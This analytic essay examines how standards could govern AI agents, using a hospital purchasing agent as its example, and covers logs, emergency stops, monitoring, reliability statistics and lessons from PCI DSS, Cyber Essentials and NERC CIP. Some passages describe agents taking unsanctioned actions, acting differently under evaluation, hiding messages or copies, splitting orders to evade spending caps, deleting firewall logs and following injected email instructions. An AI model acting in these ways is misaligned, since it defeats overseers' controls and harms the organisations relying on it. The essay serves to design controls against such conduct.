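Tamper-evident logs address this by keeping a record that the agent can't change undetected. Typically, each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if an entry is altered or removed. An intruder may still damage the log, but an auditor will see that someone has. Zorz adds that Microsoft wants people to be able to read the logs, which rules out machine output that only another model could interpret.

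Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the agent. For the glove order, it would contain:

- the account that the agent used and the authority it had
- the rule that applied, and whether that rule allowed the order
- the stock level, budget and supplier list at the time
- the exact order, with supplier, quantity and price
- any approval or exception, and who gave it
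- the purchase order number in the supplier's or hospital's system
- a link to the full trace of the agent's steps.

Leaving out one item can undermine the others. In one of their examples, an agent correctly waits for approval, but the log doesn't record who approved the purchase or what information that person had. Even if the purchase was fine, the organisation can't prove it.

Logs mostly help after an agent has acted, and nobody has shown how much they help. Koch and Wellbrock suggest that organisations with complete records will settle disputes more cheaply, but they offer this as a proposition for others to test. A full log also costs money to store and review, and its copy of everything the agent read in the purchasing mailbox is confidential and needs protection.

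An emergency stop should work whether or not the agent cooperates. A model may not obey an instruction to stop, so it is safer to cancel the agent's credentials, so that the mail server and ordering system reject its requests, and to shut down the computer process that runs it. For the most consequential systems, Zorz reports, Microsoft wants evidence that the emergency stop runs independently of the AI, that the AI can't override it, and that someone has tested it under realistic conditions. Many deployers appear to fall short of this standard, since few in EY's survey were sure they could halt an agent at once.

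Stopping an agent also depends on somebody noticing the problem. At the British institute, the alarm came three days after the agents began taking unsanctioned actions. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. On that view, a standard that required a way to stop agents but not live monitoring would give deployers false confidence. In July, ASD (2026) recommended the two together, along with alerts for abnormal behaviour.

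Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. Saul tells organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without disrupting their live services, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The hospital can safely switch off its purchasing agent for a day if a clerk still knows how to order gloves. If nobody does, staff will hesitate to stop the agent, so the standard should also require a manual fallback.

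Someone also needs the authority to act outside working hours. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA has urged advance authorisation in its advice on intrusions into government and critical infrastructure. The same arrangement makes sense for an organisation's own agents.

### Testing before use and after changes

Testing is the hardest requirement to specify because an agent can change after it has been tested. The developer might update the model, the deployer might add a tool or a permission, or someone might edit the agent's instructions. The British institute's exception for hacking tests shows the danger of relying on an old judgement.

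Passing a test may also be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in ordinary use. ASD warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation and may develop abilities their designers did not expect. One response, which GovTech Review lists among the steps in ASD's advice, is to extend an agent's freedom in stages as confidence in it grows. The hospital might let the agent draft orders for a month, then place orders under £500, and only later work up to £5,000. This would delay full use of the agent, and the hospital would have to start again from a lower limit after a major change of model.

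Controls are easier to test than the agent. Under the American practices, laboratories should have both people and AI systems attack their control measures before relying on them, and should use AI attackers alone only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. A hospital could run a modest version in an hour by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to place a £6,000 order, open the payroll mailbox and change a supplier's bank details. All three attempts should fail. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves that day, and an auditor can repeat the test.

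Microsoft also wants sector regulators to direct operators of critical infrastructure to check that essential services keep running under automated, persistent attack, Zorz reports. Such a rule would apply even to a hospital that had never used an agent. It would help with break-ins by other people's agents, which a standard for deployers doesn't cover.

### Reporting, and Microsoft's 72 hours

Microsoft's framework puts much of the reporting duty on deployers. A company that puts another firm's model to work would normally have to report critical incidents itself, and would have 72 hours after confirming one to send the government a first notice. According to Zorz, the duty would cover:

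- stolen or extracted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- containment failures with consequences for national security
- safeguard failures that substantially cause significant harm to a third party.

This threshold is narrow. If a forged email led the hospital's agent to pay a fraudster £3,600, the hospital probably wouldn't have to report it, because the loss is small and falls on the hospital itself. The Medicare case might not qualify either, because its direct effects seem to have been minor, even though it prompted Australia's review to raise mandatory reporting.

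There are reasonable grounds for keeping the reporting duty narrow. Problems and near misses are so common, judging by EY's survey, that a regulator would learn little from receiving reports of them all. Microsoft proposes handling near misses and warning signals separately, through protected sharing. It also wants a single place to file reports, so that companies don't have to report the same event to their AI, cyber security, privacy and sector regulators.

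A weakness of the reporting deadline is that it runs from confirmation of the incident, so an organisation that investigates slowly gets more time than one that investigates promptly. A stricter rule could require a brief notice when the organisation first has good reason to suspect a critical incident, with the details to follow. Regulators would then receive some false alarms, which seems a reasonable trade-off for serious incidents.

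Many deployers would struggle with either version. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who specialises in data and cyber security, observes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that not many organisations have updated their incident plans to handle AI. It is also unclear who should report when several companies are involved. The hospital's software supplier, for example, might well see a failure before the hospital does. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an issue that still needs work.

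### The ten American practices

The American agencies' document is the most detailed of the three on what to do when an agent exceeds its authority. Its title says "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build the organisation's readiness to respond |
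| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents responsible |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents restart |
| Report | 8. Work with the organisations affected; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public |

Under the document's technical controls, laboratories should limit agents' network access to a list of permitted destinations where possible, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also discard computing infrastructure after one use, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and look for places where agents could leave messages or copies of themselves. These measures closely fit the Hugging Face incident, which is unsurprising because the document was written three months after it.

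The second practice includes drills, severity scores, outside auditors, and a way for outsiders to report finding an agent in their systems. Johnson reports that the document also calls for executives to be involved in restart decisions, after staff have told them the risks. This is a good use of human approval because these decisions are rare and important.

The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that they "may also apply" to deployers. A hospital could adopt the advice on least privilege, permitted destinations and drills almost unchanged, but it doesn't need advice on preventing an agent from copying model weights it doesn't hold. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously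 exposed. Under the practices, laboratories should coordinate with affected parties, but victims can't insist on this while the practices remain voluntary.

The definitions would matter a great deal if a legislature turned the practices into law. In this document, a control incident involves significant, uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

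The hospital agent's split order would be a control incident if it were significant enough, and the agencies expressly give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The agent's other two possible failures, paying a fraudster after a forged email and ordering the wrong size of glove, would not be control incidents.

The exclusion makes sense in a document about agents that misbehave unprompted, since the agencies already publish plenty of advice on attackers, but it would work badly in a legal duty to report incidents. When the hospital finds that £8,000 has gone to an unknown account, it won't know whether the agent acted alone or followed an instruction hidden in an email, and it may take weeks to find out. The duty to report should depend on what the agent did, and the investigation can then look for the cause.

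### Guidance and overlays for deployers

Deployers have had the joint guidance from ASD and its partners since May. It uses short scenarios to explain the risks. In one, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend handling agents within an organisation's existing cyber security framework because an agent is still software on a network. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, since it may be better to simplify or drop a low-value process.

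The one strict part of the guidance is its advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many organisations clearly don't follow it, since a fifth of those in EY's survey let agents start financial transactions. But the advice would be hard to enforce as written, because "low-risk" can be read in many ways. The hospital could reasonably say that ordering gloves is low-risk, and an auditor could reasonably object that the agent has credentials for the hospital's purchasing system.

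NIST's control overlays could be much more exact than the joint guidance. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's large catalogue and adapts them for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay could name the controls a hospital should apply, where the joint guidance tells it to manage privileges carefully. According to Digital Health Insights, NIST plans one overlay for single agents, such as coding assistants that act within a company's systems, and another for groups of agents that coordinate on complex work.

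Unfortunately, the agent overlays are a long way off. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025, and in October 2026 the page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The latest draft on the page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications. The agent overlays will concentrate on protecting information and its users, which should help with the forged email, but it's less clear that they will deal with an agent that splits an order.

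### Clauses for the hospital's agent

Without an overlay, somebody has to turn the guidance into clauses. Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for which requirements software can enforce while the agent works. The software must be able to see the event before it happens, the rule must be precise enough to apply, and there must be time to step in. If one of these conditions fails but the records would still show whether the agent complied, an auditor can check them afterwards. If people disagree about what the rule means, applying it requires human judgement.

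Their worked example is also a procurement agent. The rule "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" passes easily. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not pass, because reasonable people differ about what is fair, so they leave it to review and periodic audit. They classified these rules by their own judgement, without an experiment, and accept that others might classify some differently.

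For the hospital, the clauses might look like this (the figures are only illustrations):

| Requirement | A clause that an auditor could check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | The agent has its own account in each system, and a register names the employee responsible | Whether that employee understands the agent |
| Least privilege | The account cannot open other mailboxes or edit bank details | Which access the task really needs |
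| Limits outside the model | The ordering system checks the supplier list at the moment of sending, and blocks more than £5,000 a week per supplier without approval | Where to set the figure, and what counts as an emergency |
| Human approval | The manager sees the supplier, quantity, price and usual order before deciding | Whether the manager thought about it |
| Logs | The agent cannot alter the log, and every order has a complete record | How closely anyone reads it |
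| Emergency stop | Staff can cancel the agent's access within five minutes, and practise twice a year | When to use it |
| Testing | Staff repeat the control tests after any change of model, tool or permission | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Reporting | The hospital gives notice within 72 hours | Whether the harm was "significant" |

The clauses about access are the easiest to check and have the best evidence behind them. A standard could start there, and most hospitals could comply without new technology. The right-hand column shows how a deployer could satisfy the auditor but miss the purpose of a clause. For example, a hospital could name an owner who has never looked at the agent, or give the agent access to every mailbox because the task might need them. An auditor with some knowledge of purchasing would catch both, but that means paying for skilled auditors instead of people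 who only follow a checklist.

An agent can also follow the wording of a precise clause while defeating its purpose. If the ordering system limits spending with each supplier, an agent ordering £8,000 of gloves can stay under the limit by buying half from each of two approved suppliers. The hospital could add a limit for each type of product, but it would probably discover another gap later. Whoever maintains the standard would need to revise it as such cases emerge, which is another reason to collect reports of near misses.

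An agent could comply with every clause in the table and still order size S gloves for wards that need size L. It could use its own account, buy from an approved supplier, stay under the limit and keep a perfect log. A standard that covered this failure would have to set an acceptable error rate and a method for measuring it.

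## Can an agent's reliability be measured well enough to enforce a standard?

A hospital can measure how often its purchasing agent makes common mistakes, such as ordering the wrong glove size, and a standard could set a limit on them. Rare disasters are much harder to regulate this way because no affordable test can show that an agent will almost never pay a fraudster or wipe a database. A good test result is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave under attack or after its next update. For these failures, it makes more sense to regulate what the agent can access.

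### Why an average misleads

Suppose the agent gets 95% of its orders right, and its mistakes are independent of one another. Its chance of getting eight orders right in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If it placed eight orders a day, it would make at least one mistake on about one day in three.

Two agents with the same average failure rate can also fail in very different ways. One might fail on a random 5% of orders. Another might handle every order correctly except the 5% where a supplier offers a substitute. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the hospital can send all substitutions to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

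The hospital has to repeat the same order several times to tell the two agents apart. If it repeats each order eight times, the first agent has a 66% chance of getting all eight attempts right on any given order. The second will get all eight right on 95% of orders and none right on the rest.

Researchers measure an agent's success over repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can throw bad attempts away. Pass^k counts the task only if all k attempts succeed, which suits a hospital that bears the consequences of every order its agent sends.

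Researchers introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a simulated customer service desk. The original scores are for models that developers have long since replaced. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. If the agent had been equally likely to fail on every run, whatever the task, the second figure would have been under 2%, so it was evidently dependable on some tasks but not on others.

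### What repeated runs have found

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often solved a task on some attempts but failed it on others, and small models were frequently as consistent as large ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. In the customer service tasks, agents broke the rule about charging or refunding the correct amount more often than any other rule.

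Later results suggest that reliability may improve with capability on some kinds of work, although Rabanser and colleagues saw little of this on theirs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose faults in software systems, with three attempts at each case. The stronger model solved only slightly more cases at least once, but it solved just 7–8% of cases in some attempts and not others, compared with 32–36% for the weaker model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the most accurate was also the most consistent.

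But agents are still often inconsistent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and the score changed on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. The average score barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled out, so an inspector who looked only at the average would have missed the inconsistency.

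The newest models still answer simple questions inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short puzzles, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four similar questions correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

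These figures overstate the error rate on ordinary work, because the researchers selected questions that earlier models had failed. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, which a purchasing agent seldom has to do. The models also had no tools, so they were not working as agents. The study also tested people, who got 91% of a comparable set of questions right, so a standard that required perfection would hold agents to a higher level than the hospital's clerks meet.

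A pass-or-fail score can also miss important differences between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran clinical agents five times on identical patient records. The agent using one model, at a setting that allows ordinary randomness, placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of these, runs that placed an order disagreed about its clinical content, such as the dose or the test. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failure all five times. The two models in the study were small and usually failed the tasks, so the rates don't apply to better agents. Still, an assessor should compare the orders as well as the scores.

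A hospital can check an agent's consistency without knowing the right answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents got 90% of results right in conditions where they used their tools consistently, and 61% where they did not. A hospital could have its agent plan an unusual order five times and send the order to the manager if the plans differ. This would not catch an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

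### How many clean runs are enough?

An agent with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. If it fails 1% of the time, its chance of 300 clean runs is about 5%, so an agent that does complete 300 clean runs gives the hospital fairly good grounds for confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. In general, n clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The exact bounds are slightly lower for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026) gives 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50.

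The next table shows how many failures would still be possible after a perfect test result, both for the hospital's 60 orders a day and for a larger organisation whose agents take 10,000 actions a day.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | At 60 orders a day | At 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 8 a day | 1,390 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 4 a week | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 17 days | 10 a day |
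| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | One every 4½ years | One every 10 days |

The larger organisation is hypothetical, but some companies already use agents on a large scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes each week that agents wrote and humans reviewed. Each change takes an agent many actions. If 1% of the changes contained a serious fault, reviewers would need to catch more than 13 faulty changes every week.

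Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the failure. The hospital could tolerate four wrong boxes of gloves a week, but not four payments a week to fraudsters. For the worst failures, it would want a rate closer to the one in the bottom row.

Most tests are far too small to measure an agent's reliability well enough to enforce a standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a flawed model would get a perfect score on public tests for harmful output. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts will miss the problem 73% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight tests in the review has 2,100.

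The hospital's agents would need almost 14 years to place 300,000 real orders. Simulated orders are much faster, but they need a grader that makes fewer mistakes than the agent. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model as the grader. When a second model checked the answers marked wrong, it found possible grading errors in about 0.3% of all runs. That rate is good for a benchmark, but 300 times the failure rate in the bottom row of the table.

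Human-made tests have errors too. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of 50 customer service tasks because other researchers had found faults in them. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that benchmark design choices distorted agents' scores by up to 100% in relative terms.

Reliability tests also have to cover a variety of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the agent's randomness on a given task from the differences between tasks. Running the same tasks more times reduces the uncertainty from the agent's randomness, but only adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from the differences between them.

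For example, suppose an agent gets 90% of orders right on average, and its success rate varies between kinds of order with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the hospital tests 20 orders 100 times each, its estimate of the average will have a standard error of about 4.5 points. Testing 200 different orders once each would take a tenth as many runs and reduce the standard error to about 2.1 points. A standard that specified only the number of runs would encourage the less informative test. More runs also won't correct the error that arises if the test orders don't resemble the hospital's real ones.

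### Attackers don't choose at random

The 3/n bound assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will encounter. That assumption fails when a fraudster chooses the emails. Some odd wording that no honest supplier would use might make the agent change a supplier's bank details every time. The hospital could test ordinary emails for years without finding it. The fraudster can try variations until one works, then send it to every hospital that uses the same agent.

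In Wang and colleagues' replays, planted instructions never succeeded against one model but succeeded 28% of the time against another. An attacker can also try more than once. If each email has an independent 28% chance of working, the chance that at least one of four will work is 73%. At 1% per email, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The zero result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that the researchers replayed. Developers may have trained their models to resist those attacks, and the next attacker will use different ones.

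Developers' own results are hard to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in several developers' safety reports. OpenAI's figure covered repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's covered a set of tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's covered challenges with five to 30 attempts. A reported "0%" could mean no successes in 20 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate as high as nearly 14%, or it could be 0.4% rounded down.

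A standard can still require tests by skilled attackers, as long as nobody treats the result as a failure rate. It would be more honest to report how much effort the testers made, for example that three experienced testers spent two weeks trying to make the agent change a supplier's bank details and failed. A regulator could set a minimum effort and raise it as attackers improve.

### When the agent changes

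A test result applies to one version of the agent in one setting. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a trial in which an agent screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. The agent missed two matches to a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accent marks. A test of the same model at an American bank would probably not have revealed the problem.

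Hsu and colleagues try to deal with this in a draft for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Under their scheme, a claim that an agent is reliable covers a single deployment, including its model, tools, credentials and owner. The claim lapses after certain changes, such as a new model or wider access. In their two examples, it also expires after a month.

A hospital could manage a monthly test of 300 orders. If the standard required proof of a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 3.6 million test orders a year, compared with about 22,000 real ones. Frequent recertification is therefore realistic for common mistakes but not for very rare ones.

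Not every change needs a full retest. If the hospital gives the agent access to another mailbox, it could repeat only the tests that involve email and permissions. A new model could change anything, so the hospital would have to repeat every test. Hsu and colleagues list the dividing line between full and partial retesting as an open question, and a standard would have to settle it. If every small edit triggered a full retest, deployers would put off useful changes, including security fixes.

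A developer might also alter a model without the hospital noticing. Running the same short test every day, as *GardenBench* does for less than $50 a run, would reveal a sudden drop in quality, but not a change in the rate of rare failures.

### Certificates before deployment

Tuan and Sanyal propose requiring organisations to certify an agent before deploying it. Software would write the tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. The system would approve an agent that passed at least 95% of the tests, refer one that passed between 80% and 95% to a person for a decision, and block any that scored lower.

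Their pilot mostly examined the quality of the tests. An AI model used four methods to write 1,800 test scenarios for financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, each set in the United States or Vietnam. The researchers then compared the scenarios with 125 legal requirements and with 25 faults they had deliberately put into agents.

| How the model wrote the tests | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults caught |
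|---|---|---|
| From the agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| From invented users and types of situation | 33% | 53% |
| From loose extracts of the ontology's text | 45% | 57% |
| From the full ontology | 48% | 40% |

The full ontology significantly outperformed only the invented users on legal coverage. It had the lowest score for fault detection in the main run, though it did better (51% and 56%) when two other models wrote the tests. Even the best of these results would leave more than 40% of the faults undetected, so a certificate based on such tests would be weak evidence that an agent is safe.

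The study also calls for caution because an AI model did the grading and Tuan founded the company whose system was evaluated. The paper does report the unfavourable results in full. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, which the paper describes as an illustration that nobody has calibrated against real incidents. The system for blocking uncertified agents is still only a design.

Another problem with a pass mark based on an average is that an agent could pay a fraudster in one test out of 20, pass the other 19, and be approved. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by setting minimum conditions that an agent must meet whatever its average score. In their example of an agent that reviews possible financial crime, a single attempt to contact a customer or file a report with the authorities would prevent the bank from issuing the claim.

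The scheme also records how strong the evidence is, based on whether a bank describes its own agent, tests it, or has an independent assessor test it. The description alone might reveal that an agent meant only to read a database has a password that lets it change the data. The scheme seems more useful than a single certificate, but it is a draft without results from real deployments, and it's not yet clear that two assessors would classify the same agent the same way.

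### Performance thresholds and design rules

A performance threshold limits how often an agent may fail, such as "fewer than 1% of orders may be wrong." A design rule specifies how the deployer must build the system around the agent, such as "the agent's account cannot edit bank details."

A threshold is hard to enforce because the evidence is often ambiguous. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a 50-run test with a pass mark of 85%. The results are compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". A hospital with this result would escape a penalty if the regulator had to prove a breach, but would need to run more tests if it had to prove compliance itself.

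A single failure substantially increases the number of test runs needed to show that an agent is reliable. In an example from *CORE-RL* (2026), a tester who wants 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, and 132 if three fail.

Deployers could also cheat a standard by repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but a company that made 20 attempts would have a 63% chance of passing at least once. A standard would need to make deployers register each test beforehand and report every result.

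A design rule is simpler to enforce because an inspector can test the control instead of the model. If the system blocks her from editing bank details with the agent's credentials, it will also block a confused agent, a newer model, or one that is following a fraudster's instructions. Hsu and colleagues want a similar guarantee from companies' platforms for building agents, where forbidden actions should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". An inspector can disprove such a guarantee by finding one forbidden action that the software allows.

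The inspector does have to think of every way the agent could cause a forbidden change. The agent might be unable to edit bank details but able to email a finance clerk and ask for the change. Someone could also alter the permissions the day after the inspection, so the hospital would need to monitor them. Both problems are familiar in computer security and much easier than estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

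Design rules also make the remaining errors easier to tolerate. If the ordering system caps spending at £5,000 a week for each of ten approved suppliers, the agent can't spend more than £50,000 in a week. The hospital could then accept a higher error rate, which a few hundred tests can measure. Without the cap, the hospital couldn't accept the agent without showing that very large mistaken orders almost never happen, which it would be unable to do.

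But a design rule can't make an agent good at its job, so a minimum score is the right standard for errors such as the wrong glove size. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to full use, with higher minimums for agents that act without review. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be useful to a clerk who checks its work but still too unreliable to replace the clerk.

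The best evidence for a threshold would come from real work. The hospital's agents place about 5,500 orders in three months, and the wards will notice if they receive gloves in the wrong size. A rule that no more than 1% of orders may be wrong in any quarter would allow about 55 mistakes. An auditor could check the count against deliveries and returns, without any simulated orders. The hospital would also have to record the total number of orders, which incident reports alone would not show. Before choosing the limit, it should measure its clerks' error rate in the same way, because 1% might be much higher or lower than their current rate.

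## Have binding security and safety rules worked in other industries?

Binding rules have probably raised minimum security in several industries, but there is little good evidence that they reduced losses. Aviation has the best safety record of the five cases below, but its rules depend on conditions that AI agents mostly don't meet yet.

### Payment cards

A shop that wants to take card payments needs a contract with a bank that processes them. Under the contract, the shop must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, maintain through a joint council. The standard has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over the internet and giving staff access only to the card data they need. The council has no legal authority, as Park and Hastings (2025) explain in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance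 in PCI DSS*, so the bank has to enforce the standard. Industry sources put the fines for non-compliance at $5,000 to $100,000 a month.

Most organisations don't follow the whole standard all year round. Verizon, which assesses companies against it, found that 55.4% were fully compliant in 2016 and 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Park and Hastings give Verizon's later figures as 43.4% for 2020, 32.4% for 2022 and 14.3% for 2023. They attribute the 2023 drop to preparations for a new version of the standard.

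These figures make compliance look worse than it is, because Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* takes them from interim checks, months before the annual assessment, and a single missing control is enough to fail. In 2023, assessors found only 2% to 9% of the controls missing under each requirement. The samples also seem small. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, so some of the change may be chance.

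Still, lapses between assessments matter, because thieves can strike at any time. Verizon describes a "fire and forget" approach, in which companies install a control and don't check whether it keeps working. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013 and suffered a large data breach two months later, as Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) recount in *Compliance Cautions*.

The assessments themselves can be poor. Rahaman and Wang (2020) tested six scanning services that check merchants' websites against the standard. None fully followed the council's guidelines, and they certified merchants with major vulnerabilities. A scan of 1,203 shopping websites then found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them. The paper, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describes the standard as comprehensive and says the problem is its enforcement. One explanation,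 from Park and Hastings, is that the bank responsible for punishing a shop also earns money from it and may not want to lose the customer.

Park and Hastings also argue that tougher enforcement goes with better compliance, based on a comparison with three other sets of rules. The comparison is weak evidence because they had no direct compliance figures for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and inferred compliance from the number of penalties. They divided 22 penalties in 2022 by 2.5 to 3 million organisations, multiplied by 10,000, and subtracted the result from one, which gives about 92%. A multiplier of 1,000 would have given 99%, and with no penalties the formula would give 100% whether or not organisations complied.

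Companies that comply with PCI DSS seem to suffer fewer breaches. Verizon found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant (Dissent, 2010, *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study*). Dark Reading reports that in a survey sponsored by a security vendor, 63% of compliant organisations had suffered at most one breach, compared with 22% of the others. Yet 88% of the respondents did not agree that compliance reduced the number of breaches.

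The council's own defence is stronger but circular. It holds that attackers can't breach a fully compliant company, so any breached company must have fallen short (Vijayan, 2015). Verizon's investigators found that none of the breached companies they examined was fully compliant at the time, but they would also have found a missing control at most companies that hadn't been breached.

### Cyber Essentials and careful firms

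Careful companies are more likely to comply with a standard, but they also tend to have other advantages, such as better IT staff, that make a breach less likely. This selection problem is particularly serious for Cyber Essentials, the UK certificate for basic technical protection, because applying is mostly voluntary.

In the 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cyber security minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security. The figure doesn't prove this. If careful firms claimed in 1% of years, other firms claimed in 12.5%, and all the careful firms but no others were certified, certified firms would be 92% less likely to claim even if the certificate did nothing.

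Selection is probably less extreme in practice, since many uncertified firms in DSIT's survey reported having all five kinds of control. But certified firms are a small and possibly unusual group. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts their number at just over 31,000 in February 2024, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations.

Better evidence comes from firms that had less choice about certifying. A large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, a version in which an outside assessor tests the controls. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, security incidents fell by around 80%. This suggests that selection doesn't explain all of the 92%. But the account has no comparison group, and the company may also have improved its security in other ways. The result would have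 been much more convincing if the company had picked half the businesses at random to certify a year before the rest.

The government also commissioned an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The government's summary, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, reports that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that already use other standards. This is plausible because the controls include installing security updates and removing unnecessary accounts, and many common attacks succeed where these steps have been neglected. The certificate probably reduces breaches, though by less than 92%.

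### Electricity

The rules for the North American electricity grid have more legal force. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary industry body after a large blackout in 1965. A 2005 law gave it the power to write enforceable standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. Its security standards (NERC CIP) became mandatory in 2008. Auditors visit about every three years, and fines can reach $1 million a day per violation. Stevens and colleagues cite a $10 million fine against Duke Energy for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018.

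*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had implemented, audited or helped write such regulations. All 22 said the rules provide a baseline of security for the industry. Seventeen considered fines essential, and 12 thought existing penalties were too weak to make organisations comply.

Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton studied the same standards in 2019. According to Sahin and colleagues, their study found that the standards reduced many cyber risks and left the grid better prepared. CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, which announces a talk by Clark-Ginsberg, gives a more cautious conclusion, that regulations are imperfect but may improve how complex industries manage risk.

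None of this evidence measures how much harm the rules prevented. Most of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed make their living from the rules, which could make them too favourable towards the rules or too impatient with the paperwork. Much better evidence would be hard to get, because attackers very rarely cause blackouts and the rules took effect across the whole industry, so there are no similar utilities without them to compare against.

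The interviews are more informative about the work compliance takes. Everyone said that preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time, and one consultant described a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Utilities also have to review their sources of software updates every 35 days and document the review. One missed update is a violation, even for a utility that handles 99.9% of them correctly. If a regulator applied the same approach to the hospital's purchasing agents, which place about 22,000 orders a year, a 99.9% success rate would produce 22 violations a year.

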